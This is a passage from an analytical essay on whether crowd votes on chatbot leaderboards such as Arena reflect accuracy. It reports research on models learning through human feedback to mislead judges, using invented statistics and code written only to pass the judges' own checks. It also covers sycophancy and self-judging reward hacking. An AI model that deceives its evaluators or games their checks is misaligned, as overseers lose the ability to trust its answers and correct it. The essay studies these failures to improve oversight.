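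Waiting time causes a similar problem on Scale AI's platform, where voters favoured answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may unconsciously take the wait as a sign of careful thought, so its style control adjusts for loading time. But the adjustment also lowers the ranking of models that are slow because they reason at length before they answer. That reasoning did improve some answers, since the reasoning versions of Claude beat the ordinary versions on the hardest prompts, but those prompts were too rare to make much difference to the overall ranking.

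Liu (2026), a blogger who analysed about 98,000 Arena battles, tried to separate style from quality by looking at battles between models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. In these battles, the coefficient for word count dropped to 0.14 from 0.58, so much of its apparent effect must have come from stronger models writing more. Formatting still helped to predict the winner, and Liu concludes that style matters independently of a model's quality. This may be right, but two models that are equally good on average can still give answers of different quality to a particular prompt, and the better answer might also be better organised.

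Experiments that deliberately vary the answers are more convincing. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a model's answers with explanations of different lengths and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even though the answers were no more accurate. Participants judged one answer at a time rather than choosing between two, so the result doesn't directly show how they would vote.

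In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji prepared answers with deliberate flaws and asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare them. Answers with factual errors did better than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Marking down an answer for being too short is reasonable, but ranking it below a false one is harder to defend if the aim is to find out which model to trust.

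Rankings without style control can overrate a wordy model, but style control can also underrate a thorough one. Overseers would do well to check both rankings and treat a model's score as weak evidence of its accuracy if its position differs greatly between them.

### Features nobody thought to count

A regression can adjust only for the features it includes. LMSYS began with four, and Arena later added emojis and tone, calling this sentiment control. A language model sorted the tone of each conversation's answers into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except "negative", and even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, possibly because some visitors ask the models to insult them for fun. With the new controls, xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama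 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

These preferences presumably affected the scores before anyone measured them. An overseer who relied on the first version of style control would have seen scores adjusted for headings but not for cheerfulness.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for such features without deciding in advance what they would be. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted one answer's list from the other's, and trained a small network called a sparse autoencoder to break the differences down into 32 recurring features. They then had a language model describe each feature in words and used a regression to estimate how much each one affected people's choices, with length held constant. In the Arena data, headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's win rate by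 19 percentage points. Refusing a request lowered it by 31 points, the largest effect among the Arena features they highlight.

Across seven datasets, the features accounted for about two-thirds of what a trained reward model could predict about people's choices. The remaining third comes from patterns in the votes that nobody has yet identified, so no one can add them to a regression. Some of these patterns may well reflect the quality of the answers.

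### Confident wording

Confidence is a particular concern for oversight because it can affect whether people notice errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write answers that varied in assertiveness, asked crowd workers to mark the errors, and compared the results with their own, more careful judgments. The crowd workers missed more of the factual errors when an answer sounded assertive. Hosking and colleagues also found early evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive, which would make the problem worse.

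This harm differs from that of a liking for long answers, because it can put the less accurate model ahead even when style doesn't affect votes in the other battles. In the earlier example, A alone was right in 10% of battles and B alone in 5%, and voters picked the right answer 70% of the time whichever model gave it. Suppose B now sounds more confident, so that voters pick the right answer 60% of the time when only A gives it and 80% of the time when only B does. If votes split evenly in all the other battles, A's share falls from 51% to 49.5%, and B leads.

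Whether it happens on Arena is less clear. None of the Arena features that Movva and colleagues highlight is about confident wording in general. One comes close. Some answers claimed to be able to generate images when other answers admitted that they couldn't, and the claim made little difference, lowering the win rate by 3 points. The other datasets give a mixed picture:

- In HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons that Anthropic collected for training, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question lost 14 points.
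- On Reddit, definite and unqualified answers gained 8 points.
- In PRISM, where people from many countries talked to models about values and controversial subjects, answers that asserted a definite opinion lost 8 points.

People seem to like confidence when they want advice but dislike it when an AI takes sides. The first result doesn't separate admitting uncertainty from deflecting the question, though an answer that admits uncertainty can still be useful and one that deflects usually isn't. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers before the analysis, so their results can't show whether a confident wrong answer gets more votes than a hesitant right one.

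Arena could in principle add a term for confidence to its regression. It could make a crude start by counting words such as "definitely" and "perhaps", or use a language model to rate the tone of each answer. The harder problem is that confidence is useful when it is justified. Steyvers and colleagues found that people became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when the wording reflected how confident the model really was. Penalising all confident answers would lower the scores of models that sound sure only when they are right, as well as those that sound sure when they are wrong. To adjust fairly, Arena would have to know which answers were correct, and it would then no longer need votes to identify them.

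### Agreement with the user

Votes can also reward sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The standard early study, Sharma and colleagues' *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), found sycophantic behaviour in five AI assistants and looked for a cause in the data used to train such systems. In that data, answers that matched the user's views were more likely to be preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Training on such preferences can teach a model to agree with its users. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering.

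Newer evidence is less direct. In Community Alignment, a dataset in which people compared answers to questions about values, Movva and colleagues found that framing things optimistically and leaving out criticism raised the win rate by 12 points. Leaving out criticism is close to flattery, but it isn't the same as endorsing something false. Arena similarly found that cheerful answers beat neutral ones, but a cheerful answer can still tell the user they are wrong.

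Liu, however, gave each answer in the Arena data a sycophancy score and found that it did not predict which answer won. This is only weak evidence in Arena's favour, because the score was one of eleven simple text features, which may not be able to detect sycophancy at all. "You're right, the treaty was signed in 1871" is sycophantic only if the user has the date wrong, so a researcher has to compare the answer with both the user's stated belief and the facts. Like Liu's score, Movva and colleagues' method uses only the answers, because adding the prompts didn't improve its predictions.

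An average over all battles can also hide a strong effect in a few of them. Most requests for code or a translation contain no opinion to agree with. Suppose that 5% of prompts include a mistaken belief, and that agreeing with it raises an answer's chance of winning those battles by 20 percentage points. The people in those battles would be the ones who most needed correcting, but the average gain over all battles would be only one percentage point, which a noisy analysis could easily miss. Near the top of the board, one percentage point is worth about 7 Arena points, and in September 2026 only two Arena points separated the first model from the second.

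A better test would use questions on which users often hold mistaken beliefs. Users would choose between two answers of the same length and tone, one that corrects the belief and one that accepts it. Arena has enough visitors to run this test, but it would have to show some of them answers it knew to be false.

### Why more votes don't remove a shared bias

According to Arena, the leaderboard becomes more reliable and representative as more people vote. More votes do reduce random error. Some voters misread an answer or press the wrong button, but these mistakes favour one model about as often as the other, so they tend to cancel out. The typical random error in a model's share of the votes is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the number of votes, so a hundred times as many votes make the error ten times smaller.

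A preference that most voters share doesn't cancel out. Suppose that two models are equally accurate but one writes longer answers, and voters' liking for length gives it 56% of the votes where accuracy alone would give it 50%. The typical total error, as a measure of accuracy, combines the bias of 6 points with the random error:

√(0.06² + 0.56 × 0.44/n)

The error is 7.8 percentage points with 100 votes, 6.02 with 10,000, and 6.00 with a million. Almost all the improvement comes by 10,000 votes, and no number of votes brings the error below 6 points.

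More votes can make the ranking more misleading. After 100 votes, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so a careful reader would say the two models might be equal. After 10,000 votes, the margin is about one point, and the wordier model is clearly ahead. The narrow margin is correct for voters' preferences, but someone who took it to be about accuracy would now be confident in a wrong conclusion.

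In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from battles it had created out of 10% of its ordinary one-model chats. Arena reported that the extra votes narrowed the margins of error and made ranks settle faster. They also introduced two new biases, because voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to. Arena corrected for both by adding terms to the regression, as it had done for length. It could do this because it records which answer was on the left and which company made each model, but its records don't show whether an answer was more confident than it should have been.

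Recruiting different kinds of voters might help more than recruiting more voters, since tastes vary between groups. In Movva and colleagues' data, Reddit users liked jokes and informal language, while the people who judged answers for HH-RLHF and PRISM disliked them. If a platform drew on all three groups, some of these preferences would cancel out. The preference for longer answers probably wouldn't, because it appeared on every platform in the table above, including the one where the first voters were trained researchers.

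## Noticing errors

Votes can track correctness only if voters notice when an answer is wrong. Noticing an error here means rejecting a wrong answer on reading it, using only what the reader already knows. This is less demanding than verification, which involves a check such as opening the cited source. A false positive occurs when a person accepts a wrong answer as correct. Judges who accept 40 out of 100 wrong answers have a false positive rate of 40% and have noticed 60 errors.

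### A test with Arena's own votes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people accept wrong answers and whether RLHF makes the mistakes harder to notice. People judged the same models before and after training, on two tasks:

- The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two possible answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five judges, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them.
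- The programming task used APPS, a set of difficult coding problems. Ten students, mainly of computer science and electronic engineering, had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on test cases of their own.

These judges had more reason to be careful than visitors to Arena do. A trial round had removed careless candidates, and the judges earned more for correct decisions. But most people would need about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens, so in three minutes the judges could only skim the passage and search it.

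For the reading task, Wen and colleagues ran the training twice, once with a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and once with a reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons by Arena's voters. In the second run, the model was in effect learning to win votes. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. They instead rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because judges in a pilot had usually tried two or three simple test cases.

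| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval, the share of answers that judges considered correct, rose in all three cases, while the share that was actually correct barely changed. The paper's abstract reports that the false positive rate rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS, but both figures are percentage points. The 24.1-point rise was with the reward model built for the task. With Arena's votes, the rise was 23.5 points. In relative terms, judges accepted 50 to 62% more of the wrong answers than before.

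The judges' comments help to explain the change. Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments sometimes included irrelevant made-up evidence or contradicted themselves halfway through. Afterwards, they included convincing made-up statistics and consistently supported the wrong answer. Wrong programs became harder to read, so judges relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed only 27% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58% for the earlier version, but it passed every test the judge thought of. Judges spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on the earlier ones, so laziness doesn't explain the errors they missed.

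### What survives a failed replication

The models in this experiment had about seven billion parameters each, which was small even for 2024, and they are far behind current models. More seriously, part of the training was faulty. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on the experiment but ended up questioning it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*

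Chandna and colleagues found that the training code cut each passage off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged the remaining text insufficient to settle 86 to 88% of the questions. The reward models never received the passages. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward did not particularly favor correct answers. The researchers then repeated the version with Arena votes, using the full passages, a newer model and an instruction to reason before answering. This time training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages and hid them from the reward model again, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to have depended on the model or instructions as well as the missing text.

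A version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They defended hiding the passage from the reward model as realistic, because people with limited time can't check a long document either. This does little to support their claim to have studied standard training, since a developer who wanted a model that reads well would let the reward model see the text. But their point about limited time describes some of Arena's voters quite well. Someone who pastes in a contract and asks for a summary has often not read the contract, and has to judge the summary by how it sounds.

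Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. They think this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions, which they distinguish from paid annotators' ratings. Arena's voters are users, so the concession applies to them more directly than the criticism does.

The replication covered one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human judging. It leaves the effect of RLHF unproven, at least at the size that Wen and colleagues reported. The figures from before RLHF are more reliable, because the judges could see the whole passage even though the model in training could not. Judges looking for mistakes accepted 41 to 47% of the wrong answers about the passages, compared with the 50% they would have accepted by flipping a coin. Judges also accepted 30% of the wrong programs, after spending up to ten minutes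 on each.

Later work gives the claim about training some indirect support. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On one benchmark, empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true but misleading statements also became much more common. Satisfaction and misleading language rose together, but this does not show that anyone failed to notice an error.

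In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) replaced the human judge with a language model. A small model answered school mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning, judged its own answers and trained on the verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou let the model reason first, it was right far more often, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was much smaller, partly because there were fewer wrong answers to accept. Current models are right about most everyday questions, so voters have few errors to miss. The danger of rewarding wrong answers is greatest on questions that models still often get wrong, many of which are also hard for voters.

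### Voters compared with experts

The best evidence that voters notice errors comes from Arena's founders. For their 2024 paper on the method, LMSYS took a random sample of 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest models, and either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. Graduate students at Berkeley judged the same pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which, checking facts with a search engine and spending three to five minutes on each battle. The students agreed with the original voters 73 to 83% of the time, and with each other 79 to 90% of the time. LMSYS concluded that the votes were of decent quality, and attributed most of the gap between these ranges to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

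On these figures, voters were not much worse than experts. But GPT-4-Turbo was clearly better than both opponents, and judges who nearly always prefer the same model will agree most of the time whether or not they notice the same things. Voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B in 81.2% of battles, and the first expert preferred it in 89.4%. If they had chosen independently, both would have picked GPT-4-Turbo in 0.812 × 0.894 = 72.6% of battles and Llama in 0.188 × 0.106 = 2.0%. They would therefore have agreed in 74.6% of battles, slightly more than the 72.8% that LMSYS observed. The last column below repeats this calculation for each pair of judges.

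| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Judges | Observed agreement | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | Voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | The two experts | 89.8% | 79.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Voters and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Voters and expert 2 | 83.1% | 70.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | The two experts | 79.4% | 75.6% |

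Averaged over the four comparisons, voters agreed with experts about 77% of the time, compared with about 71% expected by chance. The chance figures assume that every battle had a winner, and allowing for ties would lower them and make the voters look somewhat better. Even so, the agreement was high largely because the matches were lopsided. Under the same assumption, someone who always picked GPT-4-Turbo without reading the responses would have agreed with the experts more often than the voters did.

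The check does support the more limited claim that voters rank a much better model first, by a margin not far below the experts'. A buyer choosing between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B in early 2024 would have got the right answer from Arena. Near the top of the current board, where the leader wins only a few more battles than it loses against the 22nd model, voters can't rely on one answer being obviously worse.

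The agreement rate is also weak evidence about hard questions. LMSYS drew battles at random and did not report agreement separately for difficult prompts, so a good average could hide low agreement on those prompts. If four-fifths of the sample were easy prompts, and voters and experts agreed 82% of the time on those and 55% of the time on hard ones, overall agreement would be 77%, about the same as the average that LMSYS found. Three to five minutes with a search engine is enough to catch a wrong date but not to check a long proof. If the voter and the expert both overlook a subtle flaw, the battle counts as agreement.

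Voters have one advantage over the experts because they wrote the prompts. A person who asks about their own code or trade may notice mistakes that a graduate student in another field would miss. Some of the disagreement between voters and experts could therefore come from the experts' errors.

Disagreement can also arise when neither answer contains an error. LMSYS attributed most of the disagreement between its two experts to prompts with no single right answer. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025) gave four committed computer science students unlimited time to compare answers to questions such as how to improve the education system. They measured the students' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. The values ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 on qualities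 such as reasoning and organisation. When careful people differ this much about open questions, a low agreement rate doesn't prove that voters are missing errors, and outsiders can't easily identify the votes in which an error was missed.

### How a model can lead despite its mistakes

Even when some voters notice an error, the score may barely change. As an invented example, take two models, one more attractively written than the other. The attractive model wins 60% of battles on style when both answers are right. Sometimes it makes a mistake that its rival avoids. Then 30% of voters notice, and it wins only 10% of their votes. The other 70% don't notice, and it wins its usual 60% of theirs. Its share of the votes when it is wrong is

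0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.45

so it loses slightly more often than it wins. If it is wrong on one prompt in ten, its overall share is

0.90 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.45 = 0.585

which is worth a lead of about 60 Arena points. Without any mistakes it would have led by about 70. An error on every tenth prompt has cost it around 11 points.

The attractive model would lose its lead only if it was wrong on two prompts out of three. If voters noticed every mistake, it would lose its lead at an error rate of one in five, but would still lead by 35 points at one in ten. Voters who noticed more mistakes would therefore help a great deal but would not solve the problem.

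The numbers are made up, and real voters might punish a noticed mistake more consistently or care less about style. A 30% detection rate is at the low end of the results in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where judges rejected more than 30% of the wrong answers before RLHF and as few as about 30% after it. Those judges were looking for errors and had money at stake, whereas a visitor to Arena might be reading for pleasure.

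### When both answers are wrong

The example assumes that the rival is right whenever the attractive model is wrong, and in that case seeing two answers helps the voter. If one answer dates a treaty to 1871 and the other to 1878, at least one is wrong, and a voter who had no opinion has a reason to look up the date. Wen and colleagues' judges saw one model's answer at a time and had no such clue, so they may have missed errors that an Arena voter would catch.

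This advantage disappears when both models make the same mistake. If both answers give the same wrong date, the agreement looks like confirmation. The voter then chooses on other grounds, and the winner's score rises as much as it would for a correct answer. A voter who does spot the mistake can press "both are bad", but the scores don't reflect that information.

Arena's votes can't show how often two models make the same mistake, though models that learn from much the same public text presumably share many. Missing information may be especially hard to notice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best single system caught 71 errors, and the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, material Litvak had deleted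 from the papers. People face the same difficulty, since a missing warning about a drug interaction leaves nothing on the page that looks wrong. An attentive voter may notice the omission if the other answer includes the warning, but if neither does, the voter would have to know about the interaction already.

### Whether a crowd notices what individuals miss

Defenders of voting often appeal to the wisdom of crowds, the idea that a group can be right even when its members are unreliable. Condorcet's theorem supports this only when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. With 101 independent voters, the majority is right about 84% of the time if each voter is right 55% of the time, but only about 16% of the time if each is right 45% of the time.

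A prompt on Arena usually gets only one vote, so a defender would have to apply the theorem to models rather than answers, treating each vote as one person's imperfect opinion of which model is more accurate. Each vote would then have to favour the more accurate model more often than not. In the invented example, 58.5% of votes go to the less accurate model, so with 101 votes that model would come out ahead about 96% of the time.

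The theorem also assumes that voters make mistakes independently, and an experiment at Google DeepMind suggests that they don't. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 people checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. They could search the web, so the experiment tested fact-checking more than noticing. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time. Each sentence received about 5.5 ratings on average, and the majority was right 80.6% of the time. If the raters' mistakes had been independent, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time.

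Differences in difficulty could explain much of the shortfall. Suppose three-quarters of the sentences are easy and raters judge them correctly 90% of the time, while the rest are deceptive and raters judge them correctly only 30% of the time. Individual accuracy is then 75%. A majority of five would be right about 99% of the easy sentences but only 16% of the deceptive ones, for an overall accuracy of 78%. Majority voting removes most mistakes about easy sentences but makes mistakes about deceptive ones more common. This is a bad trade for an overseer, because an error that deceives most readers is more likely to go uncorrected.

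A panel of different AI judges has the same weakness. Zhou asked models from three families to judge the wrong answers that training had produced. The panel accepted 55% of them, even though all three models had to accept an answer for it to count. Wrong answers that had become convincing to one model often convinced the others, although the others had played no part in the training.

### What helps people notice more

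More time might help judges notice errors, but its effect is uncertain because neither Wen and colleagues nor LMSYS gave some judges longer than others. People can still miss errors when they have plenty of time. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers with a median of five years' Python experience to review ChatGPT code into which other programmers had inserted subtle bugs. The reviewers spent about 50 minutes on a typical example and could run the code and consult manuals, but they still missed many of the bugs.

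Experts also miss errors, including large ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which were deliberately wrong. They detected 29% of the errors when a rating was off by two points, 41% at three points and 55% at four.

#### Written critiques

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI also trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write comments pointing out problems in code. It caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the paid reviewers did. On code with naturally occurring errors, programmers preferred model-written critiques to human-written ones in 63% of cases. Critics of this kind also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless. Those raters were doing much the same job as preference voters.

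McAleese and colleagues gave three reasons for the reviewers' weaker results. The most important was that people wrote shorter reviews with fewer comments. They also sometimes didn't know a particular programming library, and some of the bugs were difficult. A written critique helps with the first two because it points to specific lines and explains what might be wrong with them.

The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, which could persuade a person to reject good code. Reviewers who worked from a critique and could edit or delete its comments caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones. A voter who saw critiques of both answers would also have to separate real errors from invented ones, and a voter in a hurry might favour the answer with fewer complaints.

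#### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them, in the hope that each system will expose the other's mistakes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with 507 people as part of the study *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The questions were about unfamiliar scientific and technical developments, and about half of the participants began with a mistaken belief about the subject. One group chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another group questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, which was false in half of the sessions. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference small enough to be chance.

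A chatbot's answer resembles advice from a single adviser, because it presents one case unopposed. An Arena battle offers some of the contrast of a debate by showing two answers side by side, although on many prompts they agree. It lacks a debate's criticism, because neither model is given the other's answer to rebut.

Carro and colleagues also found that a majority vote among judges who had read the debate was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 43.1% for the same groups before reading it. Nearly all of this gain came from the debate, since individual judges in the pooled data were already right 61.3% of the time after reading it. Giving confident judges' votes more weight raised the group figure to 65.3%, and letting people discuss the question afterwards made no difference. Judges who reported at least 75% confidence were right 74% of the time, but Arena voters can't record how confident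 they are.

Other experiments have had mixed results. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate improved people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19, compared with a single adviser, even when they held strong beliefs beforehand. Carro and colleagues review earlier research in which short debates about a text did not help people who couldn't read the whole text, but debates did help when the debaters had access to a hidden source. Debate is also only a modest aid in absolute terms, since participants in the 2026 study still chose the false statement more than four times in ten after reading one.

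#### Evidence without a verdict

Help can also make judgment worse if people accept it without thinking. Jain and colleagues compared ten versions of an AI fact-checking assistant. When it displayed its own verdict and confidence, raters too often followed it when it was wrong. They did better when it showed only search results and relevant quotations. In the most accurate arrangement, the AI rated the sentences for which its confidence was high, and people with this evidence rated the remaining 280 of the 1,918 sentences. Together they were right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

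Deciding before seeing anyone else's answer may help for a similar reason. Zhou's AI judges wrongly accepted 72% of incorrect answers when told to work the problem out and compare, but only 1.2% when they had to commit to their own answer first. This result may not hold for people, and nobody can solve every problem before reading the answer, but Jain and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on AI advice after making an initial decision. Arena could ask a sample of voters to write down what they expect a correct answer to contain before showing them the two responses.

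A leaderboard could also ask for a reason with each vote, as Zhao, Rush and Goyal suggest. They mainly want to make voters think and to filter out careless ones, but the reasons would also separate votes against a factual error from votes against a dull tone. Every extra step reduces participation, which is why the founders made voting so quick. A smaller panel with critiques, evidence and more time could run alongside the ordinary vote. Its organisers would need to keep measuring whether the critiques and evidence still helped. As Jain and colleagues' raters gained experience, the search results stopped improving their accuracy, and the versions of the assistant that pushed them towards an answer began to lower it.

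## Verifying correctness

A voter can read an answer carefully, find nothing wrong with it and still not know whether it is right. Suppose a tenant asks how much notice a landlord has to give, and one answer says two months and links to a government page. The page describes the law of another country, but the tenant won't see that without opening the link. Arena counts the tenant's vote the same whether or not the tenant opened it.

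Citations are a useful test of whether voters check answers, because a link makes checking about as easy as it can be. If enough voters follow the links, answers whose sources support them should win more votes than answers whose sources don't. Researchers have looked for this pattern on two platforms, and their results seem to conflict.

### Relevant and irrelevant links on Search Arena

Arena opened Search Arena, its web-search section, in March 2025. In the first seven weeks, Miroyan and colleagues collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models, from 11,650 users in 136 countries. Only about a fifth of the prompts were simple factual lookups. Answers had between four and seven citations on average, depending on the type of question, so a voter who followed every link in both answers would have to read about a dozen pages. At a minute per page, this would take about 12 minutes,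 at least twice as long as LMSYS's graduate students spent on a battle when they checked facts for the founders.

The researchers examined about 800 conversations, roughly 100 for each of eight types of request, to find out whether the content of the sources mattered. A language model split each answer into claims, compared each claim with the web page cited for it, and labelled the citation as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. The researchers then added the number of citations with each label to the Bradley–Terry formula, as style control adds length and formatting.

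Between equally strong models, an answer with one standard deviation more supporting citations would win about 57.2% of the time (coefficient 0.29), and an answer with one standard deviation more irrelevant citations about 56.7% (coefficient 0.27). Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of citations may influence voters. Many of the irrelevant citations would have been hard to recognise as irrelevant without opening them, because the models cited loosely related pages or drew conclusions that went slightly beyond the source.

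These results have other possible explanations. Longer answers tend to contain more citations of every kind, so voters' preference for longer answers could explain part of both coefficients. Contradicting citations may also have been too rare in 800 conversations for the regression to detect whether voters penalized them. But if voters had checked many of the links, supporting citations should have had a clear advantage over irrelevant ones, and they had almost none.

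Voters did react to the type of source. Links to technical sites, community blogs and social media slightly raised an answer's chances of winning, and links to Wikipedia slightly lowered them. The researchers read the losing answers and found some sensible reasons for this. Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question, or out of date when someone had asked about recent news.

Votes can also reflect accuracy when voters check nothing. Miroyan and colleagues entered two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the ordinary text board, one with web search and one without, and hid the citations. Over 544 battles the two were about level, with 143 wins for the search version, 156 for the other and 245 ties. On factual lookups, however, voters preferred the search version by a margin that chance would not easily explain. The researchers attribute this to its precise dates, names and figures.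 A model that has just read a relevant page is more likely to get such details right, so these votes probably favoured the more accurate answers. However, invented details can look just as precise, and made-up statistics helped to persuade the judges in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

### Researchers as voters

SciArena's voters, who are researchers asking about scientific literature, seem to care much more about what a citation contains. Zhao and colleagues used a language model to separate citations that supported the answer from those that were irrelevant or contradicted it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.155 and the others −0.154. An answer with one standard deviation more supporting citations and one standard deviation fewer of the others would beat an equally strong model's answer about 58% of the time. The number of citations hardly mattered, with a coefficient of 0.039,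 compared with 0.209 on Search Arena.

The researchers' votes were also consistent. When a second expert from a similar field judged the same pair of answers, the two agreed 82% of the time, and experts who judged a pair again after at least two weeks made the same choice 94% of the time. On Search Arena, three experts who reviewed 100 battles agreed with the original voters in 68% of those with a winner, where guessing would give 50%. But consistent votes don't prove that voters checked the answers, because an answer that misleads an expert once may well mislead the same expert two weeks later.

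A review of votes from SciArena's wider public suggests that verification depends on knowing the subject. Three of the platform's authors, all scientists with no reason to hurry, looked at 150 of these votes and could not assess 17 because the material was unfamiliar. They considered 9% of the rest wrong and another 17% debatable.

Even the negative coefficient for bad citations doesn't show that SciArena's voters opened the papers. A specialist who sees a familiar paper on image recognition cited to support a claim about translation can notice the mismatch without opening it. Most visitors to Search Arena would not have the knowledge to do this.

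### Fewer citations, more sources

A third analysis complicates the picture, because it reaches a different conclusion about the number of citations from SciArena's own votes. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, took 12,249 of these votes, all from battles that had a winner and in which both answers contained citations. They measured the number of citations separately from their diversity, which they defined as

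diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source i. Eight citations to eight different papers give a diversity of 3. If the eight citations are split evenly between two papers, the diversity is 1, and if they all go to one paper, it is 0.

With length and the amount of unique content held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in citation diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points. The same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. Since the regression also holds diversity constant, the negative effect applies to answers that add citations without citing more sources, for example by citing the same two papers after every sentence. It doesn't mean that researchers dislike well-referenced answers.

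Hou and colleagues found the same two preferences in ResearchQA, a smaller dataset in which annotators with doctoral-level training compared answers from two models. There they could also count mismatches, meaning numbers in the text with no entry in the reference list, or entries that the text never cited. An increase of one standard deviation in mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points. Penalizing mismatches is sensible, but a reader can spot them without opening a source, so this is again evidence only that annotators noticed visible flaws. The result also rests on only 169 comparisons.

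### Voters, task or method

The difference between the two platforms could come from who votes, what they ask or how the researchers analysed the votes. The analysis clearly affects the result for the number of citations. Zhao and colleagues found that it had a small positive effect in SciArena's votes, while Hou and colleagues found a negative one, so the sign depends on which votes and features go into the regression.

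The difference over irrelevant citations could also come partly from how the studies grouped them. Zhao and colleagues combined irrelevant and contradicting citations, while Miroyan and colleagues kept them separate. If researchers strongly disliked contradicting citations but ignored irrelevant ones, the combined coefficient would still be negative, even though they were no stricter about irrelevant citations than Search Arena's voters.

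The tasks also differ. SciArena gives both models the same passages, up to 30, so a longer list of citations can't come from a better search. On Search Arena, each model finds its own sources, so a thorough search can both improve the answer and add citations. For example, a version of the model sonar-pro that retrieved more material won 63.9% of its battles on average, compared with 57.6% for a version that retrieved less. Some voters may therefore have preferred heavily cited answers because the research behind them was better.

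Expertise still seems the most likely reason that SciArena's voters penalise bad citations. Zhao and colleagues examined 100 cases in which voters had rejected both answers or preferred a weaker model to one of the top three, and found that conflict with the cited papers was one of the five most common faults. But neither platform showed its answers to the other's voters, so the effect of expertise is uncertain.

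A platform could settle much of this with an experiment. It could replace half of the links in an answer with irrelevant ones, then show the original to some voters and the altered version to others. Both experts and ordinary visitors would vote. The platform would also record which links each voter opened, since none of the three analyses included that in its regressions. If experts rejected the altered answer without opening any links, they would be relying on what they already knew, and their advantage would probably disappear outside their own fields.

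### Arena's automated fact-checkers

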